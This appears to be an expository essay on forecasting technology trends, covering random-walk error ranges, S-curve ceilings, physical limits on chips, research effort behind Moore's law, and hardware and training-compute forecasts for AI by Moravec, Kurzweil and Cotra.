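An average over 62 technologies is only a rough guide to any one of them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed a method that gives each forecast its own error range. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The volatility is the standard deviation of these yearly changes, and it measures the typical size of the shocks.

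Farmer and Lafond's method treats the price as a random walk, in which shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price. A forecaster who fits a straight line through all the data instead expects an unusually high price to return to the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that their method was more accurate on average, especially for forecasts a few years ahead.

Two kinds of error build up in such a forecast. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has also misjudged the drift somewhat because she estimated it from a limited record. The variance of the forecast error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the square of the volatility multiplied by

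A = τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes in the record, not the rate of decline in Moore's formula. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged drift. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the second term is the larger.

DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, makes a good example. Farmer and Lafond give it a drift of −0.45, a volatility of 0.38 and 37 years of data, which contain 36 yearly changes. A ten-year forecast works out as follows:

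1. The expected change in the logarithm of cost is 10 × −0.45, or −4.5. Since e^4.5 is 90, the median forecast is a 90-fold fall.
2. A is 10 + 100/36, or 12.8, and its square root is 3.57.
3. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.38 × 3.57, or about 1.36.
4. One standard deviation either way runs from e^(4.5 − 1.36) to e^(4.5 + 1.36), a fall of between 23-fold and 350-fold.

The real outcome should fall within that range about two-thirds of the time. The two-standard-deviation range, which should cover about 95 percent of outcomes, runs from 6-fold to nearly 1,400-fold.

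For simplicity, this example assumes that the drift never changes, that the shocks follow a bell curve and that the forecaster knows the volatility exactly. It also treats each year's shock as independent of the last, but Farmer and Lafond found evidence against this. They made 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to twenty years ahead, each based on only six years of data, and the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. They matched the errors by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year, with a carry-over parameter of 0.63. The table shows how this correction, or a shorter record, changes the DRAM forecast.

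| Ten-year DRAM forecast | One standard deviation below | Median | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 yearly changes, independent shocks | 23-fold | 90-fold | 350-fold |
| 36 yearly changes, shocks partly carried over | 14-fold | 90-fold | 560-fold |
| 5 yearly changes, independent shocks | 11-fold | 90-fold | 720-fold |

The wider ranges are not excessive. Judging by the government index that Tuomi cited, memory prices fell only about eightfold from 1986 to 1996.

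The straight-line forecast of 2006 was a 130-fold gain in computing per dollar over ten years, and the forecaster's main mistake was to give that figure without a range. For a technology improving at that speed, the method gives a range of roughly 20-fold to 770-fold, assuming typical volatility and shocks that partly carry over. The 27-fold gain for GPUs falls inside that range, while the eightfold gain for CPUs falls outside it, though not by a surprising amount.

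### Faster technologies are harder to forecast

In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology improving at a rate of 0.10 has a volatility of about 0.10, and one improving at 0.50 has a volatility of about 0.40. If the record covers thirty yearly changes and the shocks are independent, a ten-year forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 for the slower technology and more than 4 for the faster one. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this relationship, but they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement magnifies fluctuations.

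The pattern affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of prices. A fast technology can make up a fourfold shortfall in about three years, while the slow technology needs about three and a half years to make up a much smaller one. In both cases, a forecaster who expects a cost to reach some target in ten years should allow roughly three years either way, or four to five if shocks carry over.

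Long projections from short records have much wider error ranges. The Gershenfeld brothers' billionfold projection for digital fabrication extended ten years of data forty years ahead. With m at 10 and τ at 40, A is 200. For a technology improving that fast, the formula gives a standard deviation equal to a factor of about 350 in either direction, even with independent shocks. The error may be larger in practice, since Farmer and Lafond concentrated on horizons of up to twenty years. In their hindcasts beyond about eleven years, technologies also tended to improve somewhat more slowly than forecast, though they had less evidence at those horizons.

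### How unusual computing's pace is

Farmer and Lafond's estimates let us compare computing with other technologies. The yearly changes, halving times and ten-year falls below follow from their drift figures.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time to halve | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 1.2 years | 330-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years | 150-fold |
| DRAM | 36% | 1.5 years | 90-fold |
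| Laser diodes | 30% | 1.9 years | 37-fold |
| Polyester fiber | 11% | 5.8 years | 3.3-fold |
| Solar modules | 10% | 6.9 years | 2.7-fold |
| Black-and-white televisions | 7% | 10 years | 2-fold |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years | 1.5-fold |
| Japanese beer | 3% | 23 years | 1.3-fold |
| Primary aluminum | 2% | 35 years | 1.2-fold |

The table has a gap in the middle because no technology in the data improved at a rate between those of polyester fiber and laser diodes. Apart from DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest of all, no technology outside computer hardware improved by more than about 11 percent a year.

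Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gasoline, corn, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the error formula therefore describes only that group, and a forecaster does not yet know whether a new technology belongs to it.

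The original 66 were probably a favorable sample too. Lafond and colleagues used nearly identical data and warn that it is strongly biased because it came from published studies of falling costs. A large share of the data on chemicals came from a 1972 book by a single consulting firm. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, think the vast majority of technologies do not get cheaper after inflation. One of their examples is carbon capture, which oil companies have used commercially for fifty years without any decline in cost.

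A much broader survey, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), sorts US patents into 1,757 technologies and uses them to estimate how fast the performance of each improves. It puts integrated circuits at 36.5 percent a year, and only 201 technologies, about 11 percent, improve faster. More than 80 percent improve by less than 25 percent a year, and over 60 percent by less than 12.5 percent. The twenty fastest are all software technologies.

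Most of these rates are predictions. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that researchers had measured performance directly in only 30 fields, covering less than 15 percent of patents. For the rest, Singh and colleagues inferred the rate from how central a technology's patents are in the patent citation network. Individual estimates may be far off, but the overall results agree with the cost data, although the methods have little in common.

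This is a reason to doubt the carry-over claim at the outset. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is improving should expect its cost to fall by something like 3 to 12 percent a year, or by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6 over a decade. She would need measurements from the field itself to assume computing's 90- or 150-fold improvement instead. Knowing that a product contains software is not enough, because its cost also includes everything that isn't software.

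### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known success of this kind of forecasting. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, which Farmer and Lafond calculate as a 2,330-fold fall after inflation. Most energy experts had expected solar power to remain expensive.

Way and colleagues found that the usual models badly underestimated how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall. They gathered 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and climate and which governments use to plan climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by about 80 percent, compared with 23 percent in the average projection.

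Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but their builders overrode it by capping how fast solar power could spread and by setting floor costs, below which they assumed the price would never fall. Solar prices repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supported them. Governments relied on the models' numbers, although the modelers could fairly say they intended them as projections of what might happen under given policies, not as forecasts. A forecast published in 2010 that just applied Wright's law came much closer to solar's cost in 2020 than any of these models did.

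Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to project the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected it to be 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. They put the cost for industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds of the household figure, which makes 4 cents in 2020. If they used dollars of about 2009, those 4 cents are nearly 6 cents in 2024 dollars.

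By 2024 the world average for large solar plants had fallen to 4.4 cents, below the level projected for 2020. Extending the projection to 2024 gives about 3.8 cents in 2024 money, within 15 percent of the actual average. The US figure was higher, at 7 cents according to pv magazine, but still within the expected range. These are good results for a forecast fifteen years ahead.

The cost of solar electricity has recently stopped falling. In 2024 it rose by 0.6 percent, even though the cost of building solar plants fell by more than 10 percent. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), attributes the rise to financing costs, the mix of countries where companies built, and how much of the time plants produced power. The trade publication TaiyangNews reports that the average cost stayed at 4.4 cents in 2025. In IRENA's next annual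 report, Dardour and Zamora (2026) write that solar and onshore wind costs "have begun to stabilise" and expect them to fall more slowly until 2035.

Two flat years are weak evidence that the trend has ended. Lafond and colleagues estimate that module prices have a volatility of 0.15 and a drift of −0.12. If the cost of solar electricity is as volatile, a two-year pause has about one chance in eight of happening while the trend continues unchanged. The price series alone cannot yet justify the agency's expectation of a slowdown, so the agency has to support it with what it knows about the industry. Past experts also had reasons for expecting solar to slow down.

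Solar was a favorable test in one respect, because Way and colleagues chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen) partly for their strong and well-documented records of progress. Their hindcasts worked well for the first three but less well for electrolyzers, which had a short and volatile history. Even for solar, their 95 percent range for the cost in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20, and it assumes the world adopts solar power quickly.

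### Nuclear power and coal

Nuclear power and solar cells became commercial at about the same time, and a forecaster in the 1950s could easily have bet on the wrong one. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956. In the 1970s, nuclear energy grew about as fast as solar has grown recently, yet its costs rose. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Wright's law, in which costs fall as an industry gains experience.

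Farmer and Lafond give American nuclear electricity a drift of +0.13, a cost increase of about 14 percent a year. Over the twenty years in their data, that rate would compound to nearly twelvefold, but they describe the historical rise as a factor of two or three. The estimate needs caution, partly because their method calculates drift from only the first and last costs in the series. A cheap plant at the beginning or an expensive one at the end can distort it badly, so anyone who uses the method should check whether moving the start date by a few years changes the answer.

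Experts were too pessimistic about solar power but too optimistic about nuclear power. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Checking the cost records would have corrected both errors. A forecaster who extended nuclear power's own trend would have projected rising costs. She would have been wrong only if she had used another technology's rate instead, on the grounds that new technologies usually get cheaper.

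The history of coal power shows why it helps to break a cost into its parts. Power plants became cheaper to build for much of the twentieth century, and a forecaster could have fitted a respectable downward trend to their costs, but after about 1980 they started to get more expensive. Cheaper construction also could not have lowered the cost of fuel, which makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in the early 2010s as in 1890. Plants already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel bill.

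## Judging whether a trend will slow down

The error range around a forecast accounts for bad years and a misjudged rate of improvement, but it is based on the assumption that the technology will keep improving at some steady average pace. A forecaster also has to judge whether the trend is about to slow down. She can rarely tell by studying the curve more closely, because growth that is heading for a ceiling looks almost exactly like exponential growth until much of it has happened.

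### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve describes growth that is proportional both to the size already reached and to the fraction of the room still left. If M is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, the formula is

X = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Let u stand for e^(k(t − t₀)), which grows exponentially and is tiny at first. Then:

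1. The logistic curve is X = M × u/(1 + u).
2. While u is tiny, 1 + u is almost 1, so the curve nearly matches the exponential E = M × u.
3. Dividing one by the other gives X/E = 1/(1 + u).
4. The shortfall below the exponential is 1 − X/E, or u/(1 + u), which is also X/M.

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the curve is only 10 percent below the exponential. Memory prices, with a volatility of 0.38, often move by more than that in a single year.

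Suppose a technology's performance rises from 1 to 32 in ten years. Both logistic curves in this table pass through those two points, although one curve's ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other's.

| Year | Ceiling of 320 | Ceiling of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 15 | 127 | 180 |
| 20 | 255 | 994 |
| 30 | 318 | 16,200 |

The curves differ by at most about 4 percent in the first ten years, but by a factor of 51 by year 30.

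*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data show much about the growth rate but very little about whatever will slow it. The logistic formula is an assumption. Growth could instead stay exponential until halfway to the ceiling, in which case even perfect early measurements would fit every ceiling equally well.

S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, but he was wrong that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak since then. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to project about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. The count was at least ten times as high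 a year later, when Sandberg and colleagues were writing.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) tested how well S-curves can be fitted from partial data, using thousands of artificial curves with known ceilings. When only the first 5 percent of the curve was used, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the inflection point seemed to be seven years away instead of ten. The estimates stayed biased until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible, though the estimated growth rates were about right throughout. Someone who fits an S-curve to a young technology will therefore usually predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance from the start.

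Better statistics help, but they leave a wide range of possible outcomes. Wagenvoort used 120 historical growth records to build a forecasting method whose stated ranges proved reliable on past data. For solar electricity in 2050, the method's 90 percent range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference.

### Modis, Smil and the chain of S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that a trend starts to look explosive only when it has reached about 7 to 13 percent of its ceiling. In his view, the ceiling therefore limits growth much sooner than exponential forecasters expect, because at most a 14-fold increase remains, which is far too little for a Singularity.

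That argument is close to circular. Modis can place American oil at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s because he has fitted the later data. For Moore's law he had no later data, so he assumed that three more chip generations remained and worked backward to 12.5 percent.

His forecasts for specific dates have a mixed record. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of US deaths in the 1990s. Others feared runaway growth, but it leveled off near his figure. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's Poulson processor of that year, which he saw as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion, which puts his limit at about 25 billion. Nvidia's GB300, a different kind of chip, has 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United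 States, at 72 percent of the population, and would reach only 33 percent outside the US and Europe within ten years, with another wave possible later. By 2024, more than 90 percent of Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

In his book *Growth*, the Czech-Canadian environmental scientist Vaclav Smil finds S-shaped curves in sunflowers, house sizes and mobile phone adoption, but he distrusts forecasts made by extending them. *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), a review of the book, describes one of his examples. Earlier writers had fitted an S-curve to Mozart's cumulative output and concluded that he had used up 91 percent of his creativity when he died at 35. Smil found four curves that fit the same record well but project totals from fewer than 800 to more than 1,300 works had Mozart lived to 50. His objection applies equally to Modis's and Kurzweil's methods.

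Kurzweil replies that one S-curve takes over from another, and critics have mistaken pauses in growth for its end. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* points out that the apparent peak in world oil production in the 1970s was the top of one S-curve and the bottom of the next, which began with horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing. Modis used American oil as a model example of an S-curve, but US output passed its 1970 record in 2018.

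Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he makes the testable claim that periods of slow growth separate them (*There will be no singularity*, 2011). He later estimated that such a lull lasts about as long as the rapid growth before it, and he expected microchips to have a lull of about twenty years, ending around 2030. His second testable claim is that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

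Forecasters can therefore test the two views by looking at the periods when one technology replaces another. If a chain of S-curves adds up to a steady exponential, the new technology must already be improving quickly when the old one levels off, and each technology must add about as many doublings per decade as the last. If Modis is right, growth should nearly stop at each transition, and later technologies should add fewer doublings.

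The evidence from computing partly supports both sides. After 2015, CPU performance per dollar almost stopped growing, much like the lull Modis predicted, while GPUs and then AI chips kept improving. Progress therefore slowed for buyers who could move their work to the newer chips and nearly stopped for those who depended on CPUs. Computing has shifted from one technology to the next too few times since World War II to show whether a larger S-curve is flattening.

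### How much room physics leaves

A physical limit is more useful than a fitted ceiling because it doesn't come from the same data as the trend. For chips, the best-understood limit is energy. Erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat (Landauer's principle), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real chips can't get close to this figure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how close the present kind of chip could come:

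1. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum.
2. A simple 4-bit calculation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors.
3. Each switch also charges a wire, and wires probably already use more energy than the transistors do.
4. Combining the uncertain figures many times at random gives a central limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule.

After adjusting for its 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, was about 200 times less efficient than the limit on chips' energy efficiency. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and they also give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold for the remaining improvement. Energy efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, so chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. The 50- to 1,000-fold range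 gives dates from about 2038 to 2050.

The energy limit also limits how far the price of computing can fall. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip had been free, computing would have been only 11 times cheaper. Multiplying 11 by the 200-fold gain in efficiency gives a maximum increase of about 2,200-fold in computing per dollar, assuming that electricity prices stay the same. Growth of 49 percent a year would reach that limit in a little over 19 years, or by about 2042. A fivefold error in the energy limit would move the date by only four years.

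Someone forecasting computing prices for 2035 can therefore ignore this limit, but Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires a different kind of hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that energy efficiency can still improve about 100-fold with the current approach, and about a million-fold if chips come close to Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which recovers energy instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go further.

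Some other limit may stop a trend long before it reaches the theoretical one. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI expects transistors to stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers, about the width of a few atoms. The computer architect John Hennessy lists wires, memory and power as silicon's limits in his 2026 slides at Stanford. According to Ho and colleagues, the electrical charge that a given length of wire needs per volt has barely changed since 2007.

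Engineers get around some limits. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that electrical leakage would soon account for most of a chip's power use. Chipmakers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a raised channel that leaks far less, and in a 2014 measurement leakage was below 2 percent of a processor's energy use. A forecaster should ask whether a limit follows from physics or only from the existing design.

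### The growing effort behind Moore's law

A trend can slow for lack of people and money before it reaches physical limits. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of these inputs. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For Moore's law, it uses the growth rate of transistor density, which it treats as a steady 35 percent a year. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This "effective" number also reflects spending on laboratories and machines.

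By this measure, maintaining the same doubling rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved about every ten years. The blog Nintil notes that a follow-up using the same method found a similar decline outside the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to expecting each doubling of chip density to take the same number of researchers. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors per chip than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder," because each researcher now adds far more transistors per chip than before. It matters less for forecasting, because an exponential forecast assumes equal percentage gains, and those did come to require more researchers.

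The count of researchers may also overstate the effort put into density, because companies spend research money on lower power use, new products and copying each other's work too. But even if only half of the increase went into density, that effort still rose about ninefold.

A trend that depends on growing effort is more fragile than one that sustains itself. In Kurzweil's simplest model, a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, so growth continues without added effort. Moore's law needed research effort to grow by about 7 percent a year. If the industry had held that effort constant, and if research gets harder as density rises, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to 3.3 years after one decade and 4.7 years after two decades. Density would have risen about 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and 80-fold in twenty years instead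 of about 1,000-fold.

A trend like this slows gradually when spending stops growing. The price curve doesn't show this in advance, so forecasters have to look at budgets. Spending that grows faster than the industry's revenue takes up a larger share of it every year, which cannot go on indefinitely. AI hardware is a current example. Spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

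Optimists can answer that AI will do the work of the missing researchers. Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, describe how AI that speeds up AI research could make growth faster than exponential. They also expect obstacles to eventually slow this growth into an S-curve, though nobody yet knows at what point. If AI takes over much of chip research, the number of human researchers will no longer limit progress, but factories, test equipment and electricity still could.

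### An industry that planned its own trend

Moore's law also had the help of a shared industry plan, which most technologies lack. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and test equipment, all in the same year. A supplier has to wait for customers if it is ready too early and loses them if it is late. In the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began bringing companies together to write a fifteen-year plan, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors at the end of the decade. The plan listed what each part of the industry had to deliver and when, and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet.

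The semiconductor industry's roadmap was based on Moore's law, so the trend partly caused the data that confirmed it. A company that expected its rivals to meet the next date had to meet it too. Extending the trend therefore assumes that companies will keep finding the schedule worth paying for. By 2016, when a roadmap from the engineering society IEEE replaced the original, only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

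The roadmap's clock speed projections failed because coordination could not overcome physical limits. But its targets are useful evidence, because the people who set them know which problems remain unsolved. The 2022 edition of its successor, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. That is a fall of about a fifth in some fifteen years, whereas the industry used to cut this spacing by 30 percent every two or three years. Any large gains by 2037 will have to come mostly from other sources, such as stacking or specialized designs.

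Forecasters have less reason to expect all the parts of a technology to improve on schedule if the field has no roadmap. A robot maker may get cheaper processors every year and still wait a decade for a better robotic hand. But a roadmap isn't essential, since solar panels got cheaper for half a century before their manufacturers published a comparable one in 2010.

### Successors and broken trends

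Kurzweil's chain of S-curves continues only if a new technology can take over from the current one, and a forecaster can check whether one exists. The new technology needs a record of prices or performance showing that it is catching up, and a prototype alone is not enough. If it costs 100 times as much as the old one for the same work, and its performance per dollar relative to the old one grows 30 percent a year, it needs almost 18 years to draw level. GPUs passed this test in the 2000s because companies already sold them in large numbers for video games.

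No replacement for silicon can yet be relied on to continue the trend. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* reviews the candidates and finds serious problems with several of them. Superconducting computers need extreme cold and larger components. According to the post, quantum computers will probably give only small speedups on a few problems of interest and are unlikely to become cost-effective for general use. Reversible computing makes the most sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to shed. Any of these assessments could be wrong, but a forecaster who relies on one of these technologies is assuming an invention rather than extending a trend.

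The history of computing gives a rough idea of how often long trends slow down. Transistors per chip, clock speed, memory prices and CPU performance per dollar all improved rapidly for decades. Clock speed and CPU performance per dollar then nearly stopped improving, and the fall in memory prices slowed by about half after the mid-1980s. Only transistor counts kept roughly to their old pace. Four related series are a small sample, and people remember slowdowns better than steady growth, but slowdowns in three of the four are still a reason to doubt that a long trend will keep its pace.

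Exponential growth can stop suddenly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, Smil calculates that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has barely changed since. If the trend had continued, passengers in 2025 would have traveled at about 34,000 kilometers an hour, faster than the International Space Station. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the 707's speed from 1976 to 2003, so physics did not set the limit, but few people would pay what a Concorde flight cost.

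Trends can also speed up. The forum discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* contrasts aerospace speeds, which stalled, with DNA sequencing, which began to improve several times faster than before.

A forecaster who knows only how long a trend has lasted can start with a simple rule, which Sandberg and colleagues say to use cautiously. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, so a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + n) chance of lasting at least n more. A sixty-year trend has an 86 percent chance of lasting another ten years and a 75 percent chance of lasting another twenty. The Gershenfelds' ten-year trend in digital fabrication has a 20 percent chance of lasting another forty. In 1958, the rule would have given the rise in travel speed an 85 percent chance of lasting another decade, so the forecaster should use the other checks to raise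 or lower its estimate.

### A checklist for continuation

The checks work best if the forecaster writes down in advance what would change her mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI forecasts, with observable triggers for each revision. The same approach works for any cost or performance trend.

| Check | Observation that counts against continuation |
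|---|---|
| Physical limits | The known limit leaves fewer doublings than the forecast needs. |
| Inputs | Research or investment has to grow faster than the industry's revenue to keep the same pace. |
| Successor | The current technology is slowing, and no rival's measured progress will let it catch up before the target date. |
| Coordination | The industry's own roadmap stretches its dates, lowers its targets or shows no known way to meet them. |
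| Length of record | The forecast reaches further ahead than the trend has already lasted. |
| Recent results | Improvement stays below the forecast's error range for several years, on the measure closest to the thing being forecast. |

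## From cheaper computing to more capable AI

A forecaster who expects computing to keep getting cheaper still has to estimate how much computing a given ability requires. For decades, people who forecast AI from hardware estimated how fast a brain calculates and predicted when an affordable computer would match it. More recent forecasters estimate how much computing it takes to train a model. That amount has grown far faster than chips have become cheaper.

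### Waiting for a computer as fast as a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because its job is well understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
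3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest. In his 1988 book, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate tenfold (*Robot Predictions Evolution*, 2004). He also checked the new figure against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that computing power when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The check works only if Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a purpose-built machine, which Moravec found plausible but could not measure.

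| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware trend assumed | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Long-run fall in the cost of computing | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Doubling every year | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Doubling every year, and speeding up | 2023, for $1,000 |

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time or early. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could perform 10¹³ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in 2023, performed about 10¹⁵, or 3 × 10¹³ per $1,000, and gaming cards performed several times as many per dollar. This comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of his forecast, since graphics cards reach these speeds only on simple, repetitive arithmetic and he had general-purpose instructions in mind.

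In 2023, $1,000 bought about 600 times less computing than Kurzweil had projected, based on the H100's price, and about 100 times less based on the price of gaming cards. His projection also assumed that special circuits would make brain-like calculations at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If price-performance keeps growing by 49 percent a year, data-center chips will reach the level he projected for 2023 around 2039. By 2006, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he put the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the bottom of that range is already affordable.

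His 2029 date for human-level AI looks much more plausible than the hardware forecast behind it. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had done by 2026, including constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems did these things before $1,000 could buy computing power equal to a human brain's.

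Moravec concluded that AI research had to wait for cheaper machines, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. But his paper also describes big computers at a factory learning from large training sets, with the results copied into many small robots. Companies build AI in a similar way today. They can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model because they can then sell its use to millions of customers, so Moravec's reason for waiting no longer applies.

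### Cotra's estimate of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training compute required, meaning the total number of calculations, from several interpretations of how nature "trained" the brain. Epoch AI summarizes her estimates, which assume the algorithms of 2020.

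| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all calculation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

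The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. It runs from one second to 17 minutes in the short case, up to 12 days in the medium case and up to 32 years in the long case. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor shows how loose the comparison with brains is. In a 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities. Over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, that adds up to 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 500 times as many, yet Grok 4 plainly did not learn to do everything an adult can. Cotra had adjusted her figure upward partly because machines usually work less efficiently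 than their natural counterparts.

To estimate when training would become affordable, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Two years later, she moved it to 2040.

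*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices. But her assumptions implied that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she assumed. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

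A simplified version of her calculation shows how much the error mattered. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 100 billion times larger. Starting from GPT-3, effective compute would reach that anchor in 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Choosing the short-horizon anchor, which is 300 times smaller, brings the 2031 date forward by only two and a half years. The blogger Nostalgebraist had found the real problem, complaining that the elaborate model really depended on one or two growth rates. Critics spent much of their effort on the strange anchors instead.

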